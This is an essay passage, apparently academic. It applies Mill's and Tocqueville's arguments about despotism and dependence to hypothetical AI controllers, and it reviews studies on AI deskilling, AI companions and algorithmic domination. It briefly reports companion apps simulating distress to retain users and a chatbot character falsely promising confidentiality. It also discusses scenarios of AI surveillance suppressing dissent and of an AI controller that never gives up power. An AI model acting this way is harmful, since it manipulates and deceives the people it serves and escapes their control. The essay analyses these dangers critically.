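Mill thought such a nation would keep some of its intelligence. Running a household or a business would preserve some practical ability, a few scholars would pursue science, and the despot's officials would learn their trade. Everyone else would understand public questions only the way people understand a craft whose tools they have never handled.

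The woman's trouble is that she cannot influence the despot, even with good reasons. A controller who responds to nobody therefore protects people from the damage of learning to rely on charm, but exposes them to the damage of having no influence. It could avoid both only by ignoring charm and acting on good reasons, whoever offered them.

### Whether a vote makes any difference

A voter in a large democracy has almost no effect on policy either. Suppose that studying flood defences properly takes an effort of 20, and that a better policy is worth 1,000 to the woman. If she sits on a town committee of nine, her study might have a 0.1 chance of changing the decision, which gives an expected return of 100, well above the effort. If she only votes in national elections, and her vote has a one in ten million chance of deciding the result, the expected return is 0.0001, compared with zero under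 the despot. On these numbers, the voter has practically no more reason to think than the despot's subject has.

The calculation changes if she cares about other people. A policy worth 10 to each of 50 million citizens is worth 500 million, so a one in ten million chance of securing it is worth 50, which is enough to justify the effort. Under the despot, the return is zero however much she cares. But the vote gives her a reason to think about policy only if she already has the concern for the public that Mill expected participation to create.

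Mill's argument about character relied less on voting than on small public duties. He thought most people's work was too routine to enlarge their minds. Serving on juries and in parish offices, he argued, made Englishmen of the lower middle class "very different beings" from those who had only kept accounts or stood behind a counter. He thought public duties had an even greater effect in ancient Athens, where ordinary citizens sat in the courts and the assembly. On a jury of twelve, one careful person can change the verdict. So his argument counts against a democracy that offers its citizens only a vote, and it has less force against a ruler who leaves real decisions to towns and juries.

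### Why a kind ruler might do more harm

Mill claimed that a good despotism does more harm than a bad one in any country "at all advanced in civilisation", because it does more to weaken people's thoughts, feelings and energies. One reason is that good despots meddle more. Mill observed that a bad despot may leave people alone once he has his pleasures, but a good one insists on running their business better than they know how. His example was Louis XIV's minister Colbert, whose regulations tied the main French manufactures to fixed processes. People also have less cause to resist a good despot. Mill thought that nearly two generations of mild rule under Augustus had left the Romans without the spirit to rebel against Tiberius.

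This claim is very hard to accept as a judgment on the two kinds of government overall. A ruler who murders his subjects harms them more than one who saps their initiative, and terror silences people at least as well as comfort does. The claim is more plausible if it concerns only character. A bad ruler gives his subjects something to be angry about, and angry people often organise and argue. The woman by the river has no complaint that would move her to do either.

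Mill's historical examples do little to support even the narrower claim. Whatever their character, the Romans had good reasons to submit to Tiberius, because he controlled the army and each senator was afraid of looking less loyal than the others. France is a more awkward case. Mill thought that despotism and Catholicism had made submission the common character of the French, and he repeated a remark that when something goes wrong the French call for patience while the English say "What a shame". Yet the French had overthrown three kings since 1789, and the English none. Mill could reply that the French kings were not good despots, but then so few rulers would count as good that there would be hardly any historical cases to test the claim on.

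He also denied that passive people are content, arguing that those who want what others have but cannot get it by their own efforts become envious. The reasoning is sensible, but his evidence consisted of worthless generalisations about "Orientals" and southern Europeans. If a controller gave everyone in a country the same income, people would have less to envy in any case.

A ruler's kindness has opposite effects in Mill's two arguments. If he guarantees everyone food and housing, people lose most of their motive to flatter him, but they may also have less reason to exert themselves at all.

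### An all-seeing ruler

Mill doubted that a good despot could exist. Such a ruler would have to be "all-seeing" as well as good, with correct and detailed information about every branch of government in every district, and he would have only twenty-four hours a day to oversee them all. If he could not do this, he would have to pick out many honest and able officials, along with the few people fit to supervise them. Mill could hardly imagine anyone agreeing to take this on, except as an escape from intolerable evils. He then set the difficulty aside because his argument did not depend on it.

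An AI controller might remove Mill's practical objection entirely, because copies of one system could watch every hospital and every stretch of river at once without needing sleep. People who liked the idea of a good despot, and gave it up only because no human could do the job, would then have to reconsider. But this ability would not make the controller good, and it would not affect Mill's argument about character.

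The argument about passivity might become stronger when the ruler is an AI. Under Mill's moderate despot, people with an established reputation could at least hope he would hear their suggestions. If an AI system understood rivers better than any engineer, even the best engineer would have nothing to suggest. In a democracy too, an elected government might follow its AI adviser on every technical question because the adviser was usually right. Citizens would then have little reason to study flood defences, even though they still had the right to decide. Some passivity could therefore come from the competence of AI rather than from anyone's power over people. But citizens who can overrule the system still have to decide what they want, because engineering can't settle whether a town should spend its money on an embankment or a swimming pool.

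### Freedom on sufferance

A despot could also allow a free press, local self-government and elected councils, while keeping the final say. Mill accepted that this would remove a considerable part of the harm, since people could again develop a capacity for public affairs. But they would still hold their freedom "on sufferance", because the ruler could take it back at any moment, so they would legally be slaves, "though of a prudent, or indulgent, master". They would be dominated, like the wife of a kind husband, but on Mill's account they would be fairly active.

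Mill thought the arrangement could not last. Sooner or later, public opinion would oppose the ruler. If he gave way, he would become a constitutional king, and if he didn't, the conflict could end only in his defeat. Mill was similarly hopeful about education. A despot may educate his people, and this would be the best excuse for his rule, but people with a real education eventually claim control of their own lives. His example was the eighteenth-century French philosophers, who had Jesuit teachers.

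This confidence made sense when rulers needed their subjects' taxes and soldiers. A controller with automated factories and police might educate people well, listen to their demands for self-government and refuse them for centuries. The people might stay lively and angry, or they might give up if Mill was right that "the certainty of its impotence" discourages effort more than any active discouragement does.

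### Small rules

The French political writer Alexis de Tocqueville had described a similar ruler in *Democracy in America* in 1840. Roman emperors, he wrote, had enormous power but used it on relatively few people, and they lacked the information and administration to direct everyone's daily life. He feared that democratic nations would face a milder and more thorough rule, an "immense and tutelary power" that would provide for people's needs and pleasures and manage their main concerns. It would resemble a parent but would not prepare people for adulthood, as parents do.

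Tocqueville wrote that this power "covers the surface of society with a net-work of small complicated rules". It rarely forces people to act, but it constantly stops them from acting. It leaves the will "softened, bent, and guided" rather than shattered.

Mill worried mainly about people's exclusion from great public questions. Tocqueville thought it especially dangerous to take away their freedom in small matters, because petty commands thwart everyone every day until people give up exercising their will, whereas great commands are rare and affect few people.

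Suppose an AI system manages a woman's housing, and she needs its permission to paint her door, keep hens or lend her flat to a cousin. It answers politely within a second and usually says yes, sometimes suggesting a colour for the door. No single answer is important enough to contest. After a few years, she asks the system about hens before she has decided whether she wants them. Tocqueville's reasoning implies that people would keep more of their will under a ruler who decided only on war and taxes and left such small matters to them, even though they had no say in the largest questions. A controller that paid everyone an unconditional income would need few small rules, so it would largely escape Tocqueville's objection, though not Mill's.

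Tocqueville thought that people could elect their guardians every few years and still lose the habit of acting for themselves. He nevertheless considered an elected guardian infinitely preferable to an unaccountable one. He placed his hopes in associations, local bodies of private citizens, a free press, and courts that must hear even the humblest complaint.

Tocqueville's forecast has come true only in part. Modern welfare states regulate daily life far more closely than any government he knew, but their citizens still start companies, sue ministers and march against new airports. He could fairly reply that these countries kept the courts, newspapers and associations he recommended, which an AI controller might not keep.

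### What people would still do

People can exert themselves without governing anything. Mill overstated his case when he claimed that the prospect of some practical use was the only sufficient motive for mental effort in all but a few minds in a generation. Millions of people study chess, though it has no practical use and computers have long played it better than any human. Others restore old motorcycles, trace their ancestors or rehearse for months to sing one concert. Their efforts do affect opponents, audiences and grandchildren, but not the state.

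Mill's better point is that public duties teach something most hobbies don't. A juror has to weigh interests that are not her own and follow a rule even when she likes the accused. Chess gives no practice in that, but running a children's football club gives plenty, and a despot has no need to forbid such a club. The woman who runs it decides which team gets the good pitch, whether a poor family can skip the fees, and what to do about the father who shouts at referees.

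A ruler might take over a sports club out of kindness. A controller that provided everything could also provide the pitches, the referees and a perfectly fair timetable, leaving the club's committee with nothing to decide. How much scope people kept would depend on whether the controller left them the things they could do for themselves, even though it could often do those things better. In science, too, an amateur astronomer might still enjoy looking for comets after AI systems had found them all, but fewer people would probably spend years learning how.

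It is also unclear whether a private life is a bad one. Mill wrote with some contempt of a people given up to material interests and to "the amusement and ornamentation, of private life". But someone who brings up kind children, plays the cello and knows nothing about taxation has no obvious defect of character, and plenty of citizens in free countries live like that. A whole nation of such people, however, would lack the ability to notice that its ruler was getting worse and the practice in acting together needed to respond. If so, the strongest reason to fear passivity is the risk of a bad successor, or of a change in the controller itself.

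### Peoples whom Mill judged unready

Mill, who worked for the East India Company for most of his career, defended despotism over peoples he called barbarians, including British rule in India. Chiu and Taylor, in *The Self-Extinguishing Despot* (2011), argue that this is consistent with his objections to despotism elsewhere, because he attached conditions. The despot must aim at the people's improvement, achieve it, and work towards ending the despotism. Milder means, such as persuasion, must be unable to achieve the same improvement. Husbands' rule over wives did not meet these conditions, since persuasion and discussion could improve wives as well as anybody, and that rule made both sexes worse.

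Chiu and Taylor reconstruct the stages Mill had in mind. The despot first teaches obedience and steady work. He then replaces personal commands with general laws, which let people manage much of their own business. Later he encourages them to resist local tyrants and to feel part of a nation, and he brings their representatives into his council. Their best illustration of the middle stage is the peasant who pays a fixed rent and keeps everything else he grows. Mill thought such a peasant's constant worries about his land exercised his mind and made him prudent, sometimes too careful with money.

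The peasant seriously weakens Mill's general claim that a people's passivity is implied in the very idea of absolute power. The peasant has no say in the government, yet his judgment improves because his own decisions determine how much he eats. By Mill's own account of him, absolute power makes people passive only when the ruler also takes over the decisions they would otherwise make for themselves. Mill could still say that prudence in farming is not public spirit. But an AI controller that left people with farms, shops and schools to run would waste their faculties less than one that did everything for them.

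The exception is also dangerous because any AI controller could appeal to it. If the British could rule India because they were supposedly more advanced, the same reasoning could justify rule over everybody by a system far more intelligent than any human. Mill's conditions would then be the only safeguard, and the hardest to secure is the requirement that the despot work towards his own removal. Chiu and Taylor find that Mill never properly explained why a despot would do this. He suggested that rivalry between authorities might push rulers into reform, and otherwise relied on conscience and on disinterested officials like those of the company he worked for.

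The record in India was poor. Chiu and Taylor describe how British administrators in Bengal mistook the zemindars, a hereditary class of rent collectors, for landowners like those in England, and gave them the powers of landlords. The new landlords did nothing to improve their estates. Mill blamed the inability of ordinary minds to imagine a society very different from their own. An AI controller might understand foreign customs better than those administrators did, but that would not give it a motive to give up power. A law could require it to hand back power on a fixed date, but somebody would have to be able to enforce that law, which would mean the controller's power was never absolute.

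### Relying on AI by choice

Nobody has studied a generation that grew up under an AI controller. Researchers have studied people who use AI tools, but those people choose to use them and are not governed by them. A student who asks a chatbot for answers can stop, and her own work still affects her marks. These studies are therefore relevant only to the premise that people's abilities and efforts decline when something else does their thinking.

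The finding that has attracted most attention comes from four endoscopy centres in Poland. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI, before and after the centres introduced a system that points out possible growths. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 procedures in the three months before and 22.4% of 648 in the three months after, a fall of about a fifth. The study had no comparison group, so a change in the patients or the season could explain some of the fall.

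Two other studies found no loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 Norwegian doctors before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2% of procedures in the three periods. Their rate did not change significantly. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and then fell to 36.3%. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, the last figure was no better or worse than the first. Some of these doctors performed very few procedures in the final period, so the study could have missed a modest effect. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* reports that a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues found no decline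 in more than 4,700 matched cases, and that doctors who were already good at finding growths got better even without AI. That study took place at a single centre, and its team included developers of the AI system.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the results differed because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Any loss may therefore fade once the AI is gone. That is reassuring for doctors but less so for people under a controller who provides everything, because they never stop receiving help.

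Evidence from aviation suggests that automation harms some abilities more than others. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), it left pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakened their ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose failures and decide what to do next. Those abilities are closer than manual skills are to the judgment Mill worried about.

People who are still learning may have more to lose from using AI than experts do. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about a thousand high-school mathematics students. Those with an ordinary GPT-4 tutor did 48% better on practice problems than students without AI, but 17% worse in a later exam without it. A version that gave hints instead of solutions improved practice scores by 127% and caused no detectable loss in the exam. *Is AI ruining our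 skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports a smaller trial at the AI company Anthropic, in which 52 software engineers completed an unfamiliar coding task. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, against 67% for the others.

In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about a topic such as gene editing and write an essay on it. Students who could use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than those who could not on a test taken without it immediately afterwards, and 3.9 points higher a week later. Most of those who used AI asked it to explain things. Students who had it write for them submitted better essays on the day, but a week later their unaided essays were no better than those of students who had not been given AI. Only 9% of users mainly used AI this way, and they chose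 to do so, so they may have been less interested to begin with.

Fan concludes that outcomes vary with how much of the thinking is left to people themselves, although no trial has controlled this directly. Fan also concludes that the evidence does not support a claim about whole populations in either direction. This fits Mill's example of the peasant. A controller that taught people and then left them to solve their own problems might improve their abilities.

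Mill's argument also concerns willingness to try. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested this in three experiments with 1,222 people in total. Some participants had an AI assistant for a series of problems and then lost it without warning, while others never had one. Everyone then got the same three final problems and could skip any of them.

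| Experiment | Solved, never had AI | Solved, lost AI | Skipped, never had AI | Skipped, lost AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 74% | 57% | 11% | 20% |
| Fractions, second | 77% | 71% | 7% | 10% |
| Reading | 89% | 76% | 1% | 8% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers excluded people who could not do basic fractions, but weak participants with AI could pass this check by copying its answers. The second experiment fixed this, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. In that experiment, people who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people without AI. Liu and colleagues tested everyone straight after about ten or fifteen minutes of use, so they could not tell how long the effect lasts.

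Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, found a similar pattern among 124 people solving logic puzzles. Participants who spent more of their time working alone before asking for help improved more. Once the researchers accounted for this, how often participants asked made no difference. People who could get help cheaply improved least, though that result was statistically weak.

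The fraction experiments also provide a little evidence against Mill, who would have expected few participants to exert themselves, since their pay didn't depend on how many problems they solved and nobody was going to use the answers. People who never had AI attempted 89% of the final problems in the first experiment and 93% in the second. But they had agreed to do their best for only a quarter of an hour, which is much easier than studying flood defences for thirty years under a ruler who will never ask what they think.

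## When AI systems stand between the controller and the people

A head of government who rules through AI does not have to listen to people himself. Suppose the ruler of 50 million people replaces his local officials with an AI system that reads every petition, allocates flats, keeps a file on each person and answers politely in his name. People still depend on him, because he can change the system's instructions whenever he likes. But they deal with the system every day, and its file on each of them can contain about as much as a husband knows about his wife.

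### Attention for everyone

When the ruler read 5,000 petitions a year himself, a flattering petition had an expected return of 0.02 for an effort of 20. The AI system reads all 50 million, so p returns to 1. If the ruler has told it to favour people who show devotion to him, and devotion helps as much as it did with the husband in the school fees example, the return is 1 × 0.2 × 1,000 = 200. Flattery then returns ten times the effort for everyone in the country, including people who have never been near the capital.

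This depends entirely on the instruction. A system that reads petitions only to find the worst leaking roofs also has p = 1, but compliments don't help, so b is zero and nobody has a reason to include them. The ruler could switch the same system from one policy to the other in an afternoon, while he could never have retrained 100,000 officials that quickly.

The country has a limited number of good flats, so people would have to compete for them by praising the controller, as the ten officials did for the governorship. Under a human ruler, such contests mostly involve people near the palace, since few others can hope to attract his attention. An AI system that reads everything could spread them to the whole country.

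People might also have to write more original praise. People in Mao's China got by with stock phrases, but an AI system that compares every petition with every other could ignore common phrases and reward only new ones. A petitioner who must think of something new to admire each month gets much more practice at flattery than one who copies out a stock phrase.

### A record of every lapse

The system can also keep a permanent record of everything. Suppose a woman tells it, in a bad week, that the ruler is a fool. Every year for the next thirty years she applies for something worth 1,000 to her, and the remark on her file lowers her chance of success by 0.01 each time. Her expected loss is 0.01 × 1,000 × 30 = 300. If the system deleted remarks after a year, she would expect to lose only 10. Keeping quiet would have taken an effort equal to a loss of 20, so it is worthwhile if the record is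 permanent but not if it is deleted after a year.

She might never notice the penalty, because a fall from 0.50 to 0.49 looks like ordinary bad luck. A husband can also hold a grudge for thirty years, but his wife can usually tell and can apologise.

A permanent record may discourage flattery as well as rudeness, because nobody knows who will control the files in twenty years. Warm praise for the current ruler could look bad to whoever overthrows him, so a cautious person might write as little as possible and never praise or complain. The wives Wollstonecraft described could be charming because they had to suit only one man's taste, but people who must avoid offending every possible future ruler have more reason to be bland.

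### Rules in place of officials

Charming the local official who decided which of 500 people got better flats took an effort of 20 and brought a return of 100. If an AI system allocates the flats by a published rule instead, charming him brings no return. Sparks and Jayaram (2022), in *Rule by Automation*, argue that automated systems which remove the need for human discretion in government make the rule of law more complete and help people to be free and equal. Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, summarises their reasons: algorithms have no wills of their own, they leave officials nothing to decide, and they don't suffer from hunger or pride.

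The gain for people's characters seems more secure than the gain for their freedom. Most people would spend less time trying to charm someone who could hurt them, but they would still be dominated, because the ruler who wrote the rule can change it.

Officials also did some good with their discretion. One who lived in the town was easier to persuade than the distant ruler, and might accept a widow's form after hearing that she had missed the deadline because she was in hospital. Others might deliberately lose the paperwork when the ruler ordered something cruel. An AI system told to stop a whole town's payments might obey. People could therefore be more completely in the ruler's power than before, although they behaved less servilely from day to day.

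Some discretion remains, because somebody has to write the rules and settle the exceptions. Suppose 200 people in the capital do this, each with power over 250,000 others. If each of them notices 250 attempts to please, as the local official did, then p is 250 ÷ 250,000 = 0.001 and the return on charm is 0.2. An ordinary applicant would need 100,000 at stake for flattery to be worth the effort. People who work or dine with the 200 have a much better chance of being noticed. Automation could therefore make most of the country less servile but create a small group of flatterers around the people who maintain the system.

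### Organising while the system watches

Numerous dependants can combine against whoever controls them, which Mill thought wives could not do. AI surveillance could remove much of this advantage. The ten tenants who resented giving an official a birthday present needed one of them to refuse first. Suppose the official's AI system reads the tenants' messages, works out who will refuse first and moves him to another town a week before the birthday. The other nine would have followed him one after another, but they see nobody refuse, so they all bring presents.

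Surveillance also threatens the private mockery that James Scott thought protected subordinates' minds. If every phone is used for eavesdropping, a tenant who mimics his landlord has to leave his phone at home or stop. AI also makes constant surveillance much easier, and Scott thought such surveillance could help make people believe the official account.

In a freer setting, people who felt dependent on an AI service organised quickly. In August 2025, OpenAI made its new model, GPT-5, the default in ChatGPT and removed most users' access to an older one, GPT-4o. Within hours, thousands of people were protesting. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 posts on X with the hashtag #Keep4o. About 27% expressed attachment to the model and 13% a practical reliance on it. Some users pleaded with the company, and one offered to forgive it if it kept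 the model for ever. But many accused it of cruelty or demanded a choice as their right. Only 31 posts used words such as "forced", but 52% of those also used the language of rights, compared with 15% of the rest. Within days, OpenAI restored the model as an option.

These people behaved more like angry customers than courtiers. They risked little by complaining, because OpenAI did not control their food or housing and did not own the network they were posting on. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they show what the keenest users did. A controller that ran the only network in the country could have hidden the hashtag before most people saw it. OpenAI also remained free to withdraw the model again.

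### Companions for millions

AI companions, which are systems built for continuing emotional relationships, come close to offering intimacy to millions of people at once. No person can be intimate with 50 million others, so intimacy had seemed the hardest difference between marital and mass dependence to overcome. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports more than 660 million users for the Chinese service XiaoIce and 28 million active users for Character.AI. Each user can talk every night to a companion that remembers them.

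Some AI companions ask for affection, like the husbands Mill described. A woman interviewed for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) had a companion that constantly asked her for reassurance that she loved it, and she would tell it that she did. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* suggests that apps keep users by simulating distress, which makes people want to look after the companion as well as be comforted by it. So, unlike a king, a company can ask millions of people for displays of affection every evening.

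Users' affection for AI companions is often real. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), a study of an online community for people with AI partners, describes users who celebrated marriages to their companions and wore rings. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) summarises a four-week randomised trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, in which people who trusted the chatbot more at the start became more emotionally dependent on it. The same review describes a survey that linked attachment to both greater wellbeing and a less clear sense of self. The link to a less clear sense of self is closer to what worried Wollstonecraft, but a survey taken at one time can't show whether it preceded the attachment or resulted from it.

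People who depend on AI companions can suffer badly when a company changes them. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) found that changes in a companion's behaviour could distress people who had grown used to its affection. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) collected 30 cases from 2023 to 2026 in which a company altered or ended its users' companions. It had usable Reddit discussions for 19 of them, totalling 7.1 million posts and comments. Expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thoughts rose as soon as the change took effect. The study allowed for trends in unrelated communities, but people who post about a companion are probably among those who mind most, so the typical user may have been less upset.

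Eleven of the 30 changes had commercial or organisational causes. The firm that made Moxie, a companion robot, closed after a funding round collapsed. A wife could try to put her husband in a better mood, but Moxie's users could not have persuaded the firm's investors by being affectionate to the robot.

### The sale of Character.AI

Character.AI, which lets people create AI characters and talk to them, announced its bankruptcy in October 2026 and put its business up for auction. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that state attorneys general counted more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million minors' accounts, and that 42 of the attorneys general moved to block the sale. Harrison Dupré reported a few days later that the records included conversations, location information and risk scores.

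On 2 December the company named the winning bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a firm less than three weeks old. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company put the bid, which covered the brand and the AI models as well, at over $32 million, or roughly $1.70 per adult American account. Adults' accounts, characters and chat histories would move with the platform, but the buyer would not receive accounts or data belonging to users under 18. The sale still needed approval from the court, which had scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December.

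The company denied that it was selling data to a data buyer, and pointed out that users would keep their characters and conversations. This is a reasonable defence, because deleting everything would have ended users' relationships with their characters, but the users did not choose the new owner. The attorneys general say the company had promised never to sell users' data (Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*). In a test by two consumer groups, a character posing as a therapist promised that anything the user shared would stay "just between you and me" (Jones, 2026, *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*), a promise the character had no power to keep.

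A Victorian wife who pleased her husband was pleasing the man who controlled her money. On a companion service, the user loves a character, but the service's owner decides whether that character will exist next month. The owner learns only one thing from her tenderness, which is that she may keep paying. When the companion service Replika removed erotic role-play in 2023, users felt betrayed by both their companions and the company, according to *AI Gossip* (2025). After a public outcry, the company restored some of the features to paying users. So complaints, and perhaps subscriptions, influenced the company, but there is no sign that users' sweetness to their companions did.

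A controller could use an AI system to recombine affection and power. Suppose the system that chats with a woman every evening also decides whether she gets a better flat, and the ruler has told it to favour people who are fond of it and speak well of him. It can detect her moods and any coldness towards it. She performs for it every day, with nobody else there to laugh about it with afterwards. Being one of millions no longer protects her, and she has lost most of the privacy that distance gave her. Steps 2 to 4 of the character argument would then hold for 50 million people at once, and they would get as much daily practice at pleasing as any wife. A milder version of this already happens commercially. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers and companion chatbots, notes that platforms' decisions can turn attachment into technical and economic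 dependence.

### Where the likeness to marriage stops

An AI companion that controlled a person's housing would still differ from a husband, because its attention would be almost no evidence of care. A man who listens to his wife for an hour gives up that hour, so his listening is some evidence that he cares about her. The companion's owner gives up very little when it listens to someone.

Knowledge also passes mostly in one direction, from subject to ruler. After twenty years a wife knows what her husband is vain about and what frightens him, and this gives her some influence over him. His character changes slowly, if at all, so what she knows tends to stay useful. A subject who talks to the system for twenty years tells the ruler a great deal about herself but learns very little about him, and what she learns about the system may become useless after its next update.

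On the other hand, subjects can pool what they know. Each wife had a different husband, so what one woman learned about pleasing hers was of limited use to her neighbour. If one system deals with everybody, people will soon tell each other that it rewards long messages and questions about the ruler's childhood, and some will sell scripts. Flattery would then become more like the unread books that parents bought to get a child into school, a strategic adaptation that people can perform without feeling and with little damage to their judgment. The controller could make this harder by varying what the system rewards from person to person.

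Users of today's companion services can also leave, which the wives Mill wrote about could not. Do and colleagues describe an earlier study of 58 users of Soulmate, a companion service that shut down, in which people tried to recreate their companions on other platforms. Giving up a companion can be painful, but a user can do it and still keep her job, her house and her children. These services are therefore good evidence that AI can create intimacy on a mass scale, but weak evidence about how intimacy affects people whose living depends on it.

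### When the controller no longer needs people

A controller whose machines did all the work and all the policing would lose the selfish reason that husbands and kings had to treat their dependants decently. In one version of this danger, which recent writing on AI risk calls gradual disempowerment, nobody has to seize power. Machines replace workers, governments rely less on ordinary people, and institutions slowly stop serving them.

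In a related argument, the problem is called an "intelligence curse", after the resource curse in countries that depend on oil or minerals. A government with oil revenue gains little by educating its people, because that revenue depends little on their work. A government funded by the output of AI would gain even less, since oil fields need at least a few workers and eventually run dry, which gives an oil state some reason to develop other industries.

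Not all oil states neglect their people. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both had resource income of slightly more than $8,000 a head, and the same autocrat had ruled each of them since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. Infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that a ruler who fears revolt may build hospitals to prevent one. A ruler who doesn't need people's work can therefore still have a reason to look after them if he fears them, but automated police might remove that reason too. Norway, a stable democracy long before it found oil, shared its wealth widely without needing the threat of revolt.

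Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects more broadly that accounts of gradual disempowerment describe a society sliding towards disaster without serious opposition, as if people would not notice and fight back. He argues that these accounts include feedback that worsens the slide but none that slows it. He expects major conflict before or during the spread of AI, partly because people will act on what they think is coming. This is a strong objection to treating the slide as inevitable. It is less reassuring when a controller already has automated police and factories, because the best time to resist has passed.

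Whether unneeded people become servile or irrelevant depends on what the controller still wants from them. Suppose a nurse would like a better flat, worth 1,000 to her. While hospitals can't run without nurses, threatening to leave raises her chance of getting the flat by 0.3, a gain of 300. Flattering the controller through his AI system would gain her only 200, so she does better by threatening to leave, which takes some courage but no charm. Once machines do the nursing, her threat is worth nothing. Flattery then becomes her best option if the controller still enjoys admiration, but it is worthless too if he wants nothing she can give.

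A human ruler would probably still want people's admiration. An AI system could praise him constantly and elegantly, but he might not value praise he had ordered. Praise from people he can starve is not worth much more, but many rulers have enjoyed it. A company would have less reason to care about admiration, because people without incomes have nothing to spend. If the controller were itself an AI system, it might want people's approval or have no use for them at all, depending on its training.

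Most people seem more likely to become irrelevant than servile. A husband was responsive to his wife partly because he needed her. Removing that kind of need makes b smaller as well as V larger, so the net effect on a particular person could go either way. Across a whole country, though, a ruler can enjoy only so much admiration, and a few thousand talented admirers would probably be enough. The rest would be like Mill's passive subjects, except that they would have more to fear and nobody to resist.

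Where a ruler still fears revolt, people are better off as a group if they seem dangerous, because that fear gives the ruler a reason to build things like hospitals. But each person is better off seeming harmless, especially if the system keeps a file on everyone. A population could therefore behave very meekly without wanting to please anybody.

### Whose will people depend on

When an AI system stops a woman's benefits, the cause may be the ruler's wishes, a programmer's mistake or an aim of the system's own. Philosophers disagree about which of these could count as domination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists "Who, or what, can dominate?" as one of the main disputed questions about the concept.

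Sparks and Jayaram's view implies that the system itself can't dominate her, since it has no will. Hamilton finds his position compatible with theirs, because they accept that an algorithm may transmit the will of its creators and should be open to challenge by citizens. But he is more willing to attribute arbitrary power to algorithms as well as to the companies that develop them. Maas (2025), in *Freedom in the Digital Age*, attributes this power to people. She argues that the "shapers", who develop and deploy a system, dominate the "affected", who use it or live with its decisions. This is because the shapers make the important decisions, opaque systems make it hard to hold anyone to account, and the surrounding laws and economy give the affected few ways to fight back.

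In *Making Sense of Digital Domination* (2024), Maas argues that clearly explaining each decision would not solve the problem. Maas imagines a dictator who explains exactly when, how and why he will interfere in his subjects' lives. They understand him perfectly but cannot stop him. Maas concludes that people need legal powers over how others build and use AI, as well as a better view of what it is doing. The dictator's explanations might increase flattery, since his subjects would know exactly what pleased him.

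A practical test of who holds power over the woman is who could have her payments restored tomorrow. If the ruler can do it with one instruction, she depends on his will. If he bought the system from a foreign company that can alter it without telling him, she also depends on the company, and to some extent so does he. If no human can restore the payments but the system can, she depends on the system. It can also be unclear who controls an AI adviser that is supposed to serve only its user. Lang (2025), in *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors*, defends a design that would rule out interference by third parties, but accepts that it is hard to verify that an adviser is not secretly promoting somebody else's values.

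If nobody can restore them, because the system follows a fixed rule that no one can change, it is doubtful that she depends on anybody's will. Some philosophers would say that she has no master. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) compares his concept of domination with Niko Kolodny's idea of subordination, where the objection is to having another individual as master, and a fixed rule is not an individual. Her situation could still be dreadful, as living under a volcano is, but her complaint would be about the rule and the people who installed it and made it impossible to change.

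The character argument does not depend on the philosophers settling this, because people try to please whoever they think can change the outcome, whether or not they are right. Most of the #Keep4o users could not have known who decided to remove the model, but one wrote "This feels cruel, Sam", addressing OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. People can plead with or flatter a person they find behind the machine, but if they find no one, they have to deal with the machine.

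### When there is nobody to appeal to

Hamilton thinks people already adapt to algorithms the way a slave flatters a master. His examples include a man who shops for an engagement ring in a private browser window, so that ads on a shared screen won't spoil the surprise, and a teenager who changes how she behaves towards her friends to rise in the rankings on the messaging app Snapchat. Both change their conduct because of a power they can't control, but the man is hiding from the algorithm and the teenager wants a higher score. Neither is trying to ingratiate themselves with it. The comparison with the slave helps describe domination, but it blurs the difference between ingratiation and strategic adaptation. The teenager's case is more worrying for character, because she is changing how she treats her friends.

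Work managed by algorithms is a closer model of dependence, since people's pay is at stake. *Algorithmic Domination in the Gig Economy* (Muldoon and Raekstad, 2022) argues that some of the algorithms behind ride-hailing and food delivery can sustain new relationships of domination. The argument is theoretical and concerns drivers' freedom; it does not measure their characters. Bloomberg reported in 2020 that delivery drivers near Chicago were hanging phones in trees outside Whole Foods shops and Amazon depots, apparently so that the dispatch software would register them as closest and offer them work first. Wollstonecraft would have recognised the hard competition and the cunning. But the drivers were not flattering the software, and they did not need any opinion of it beyond how it measured distance.

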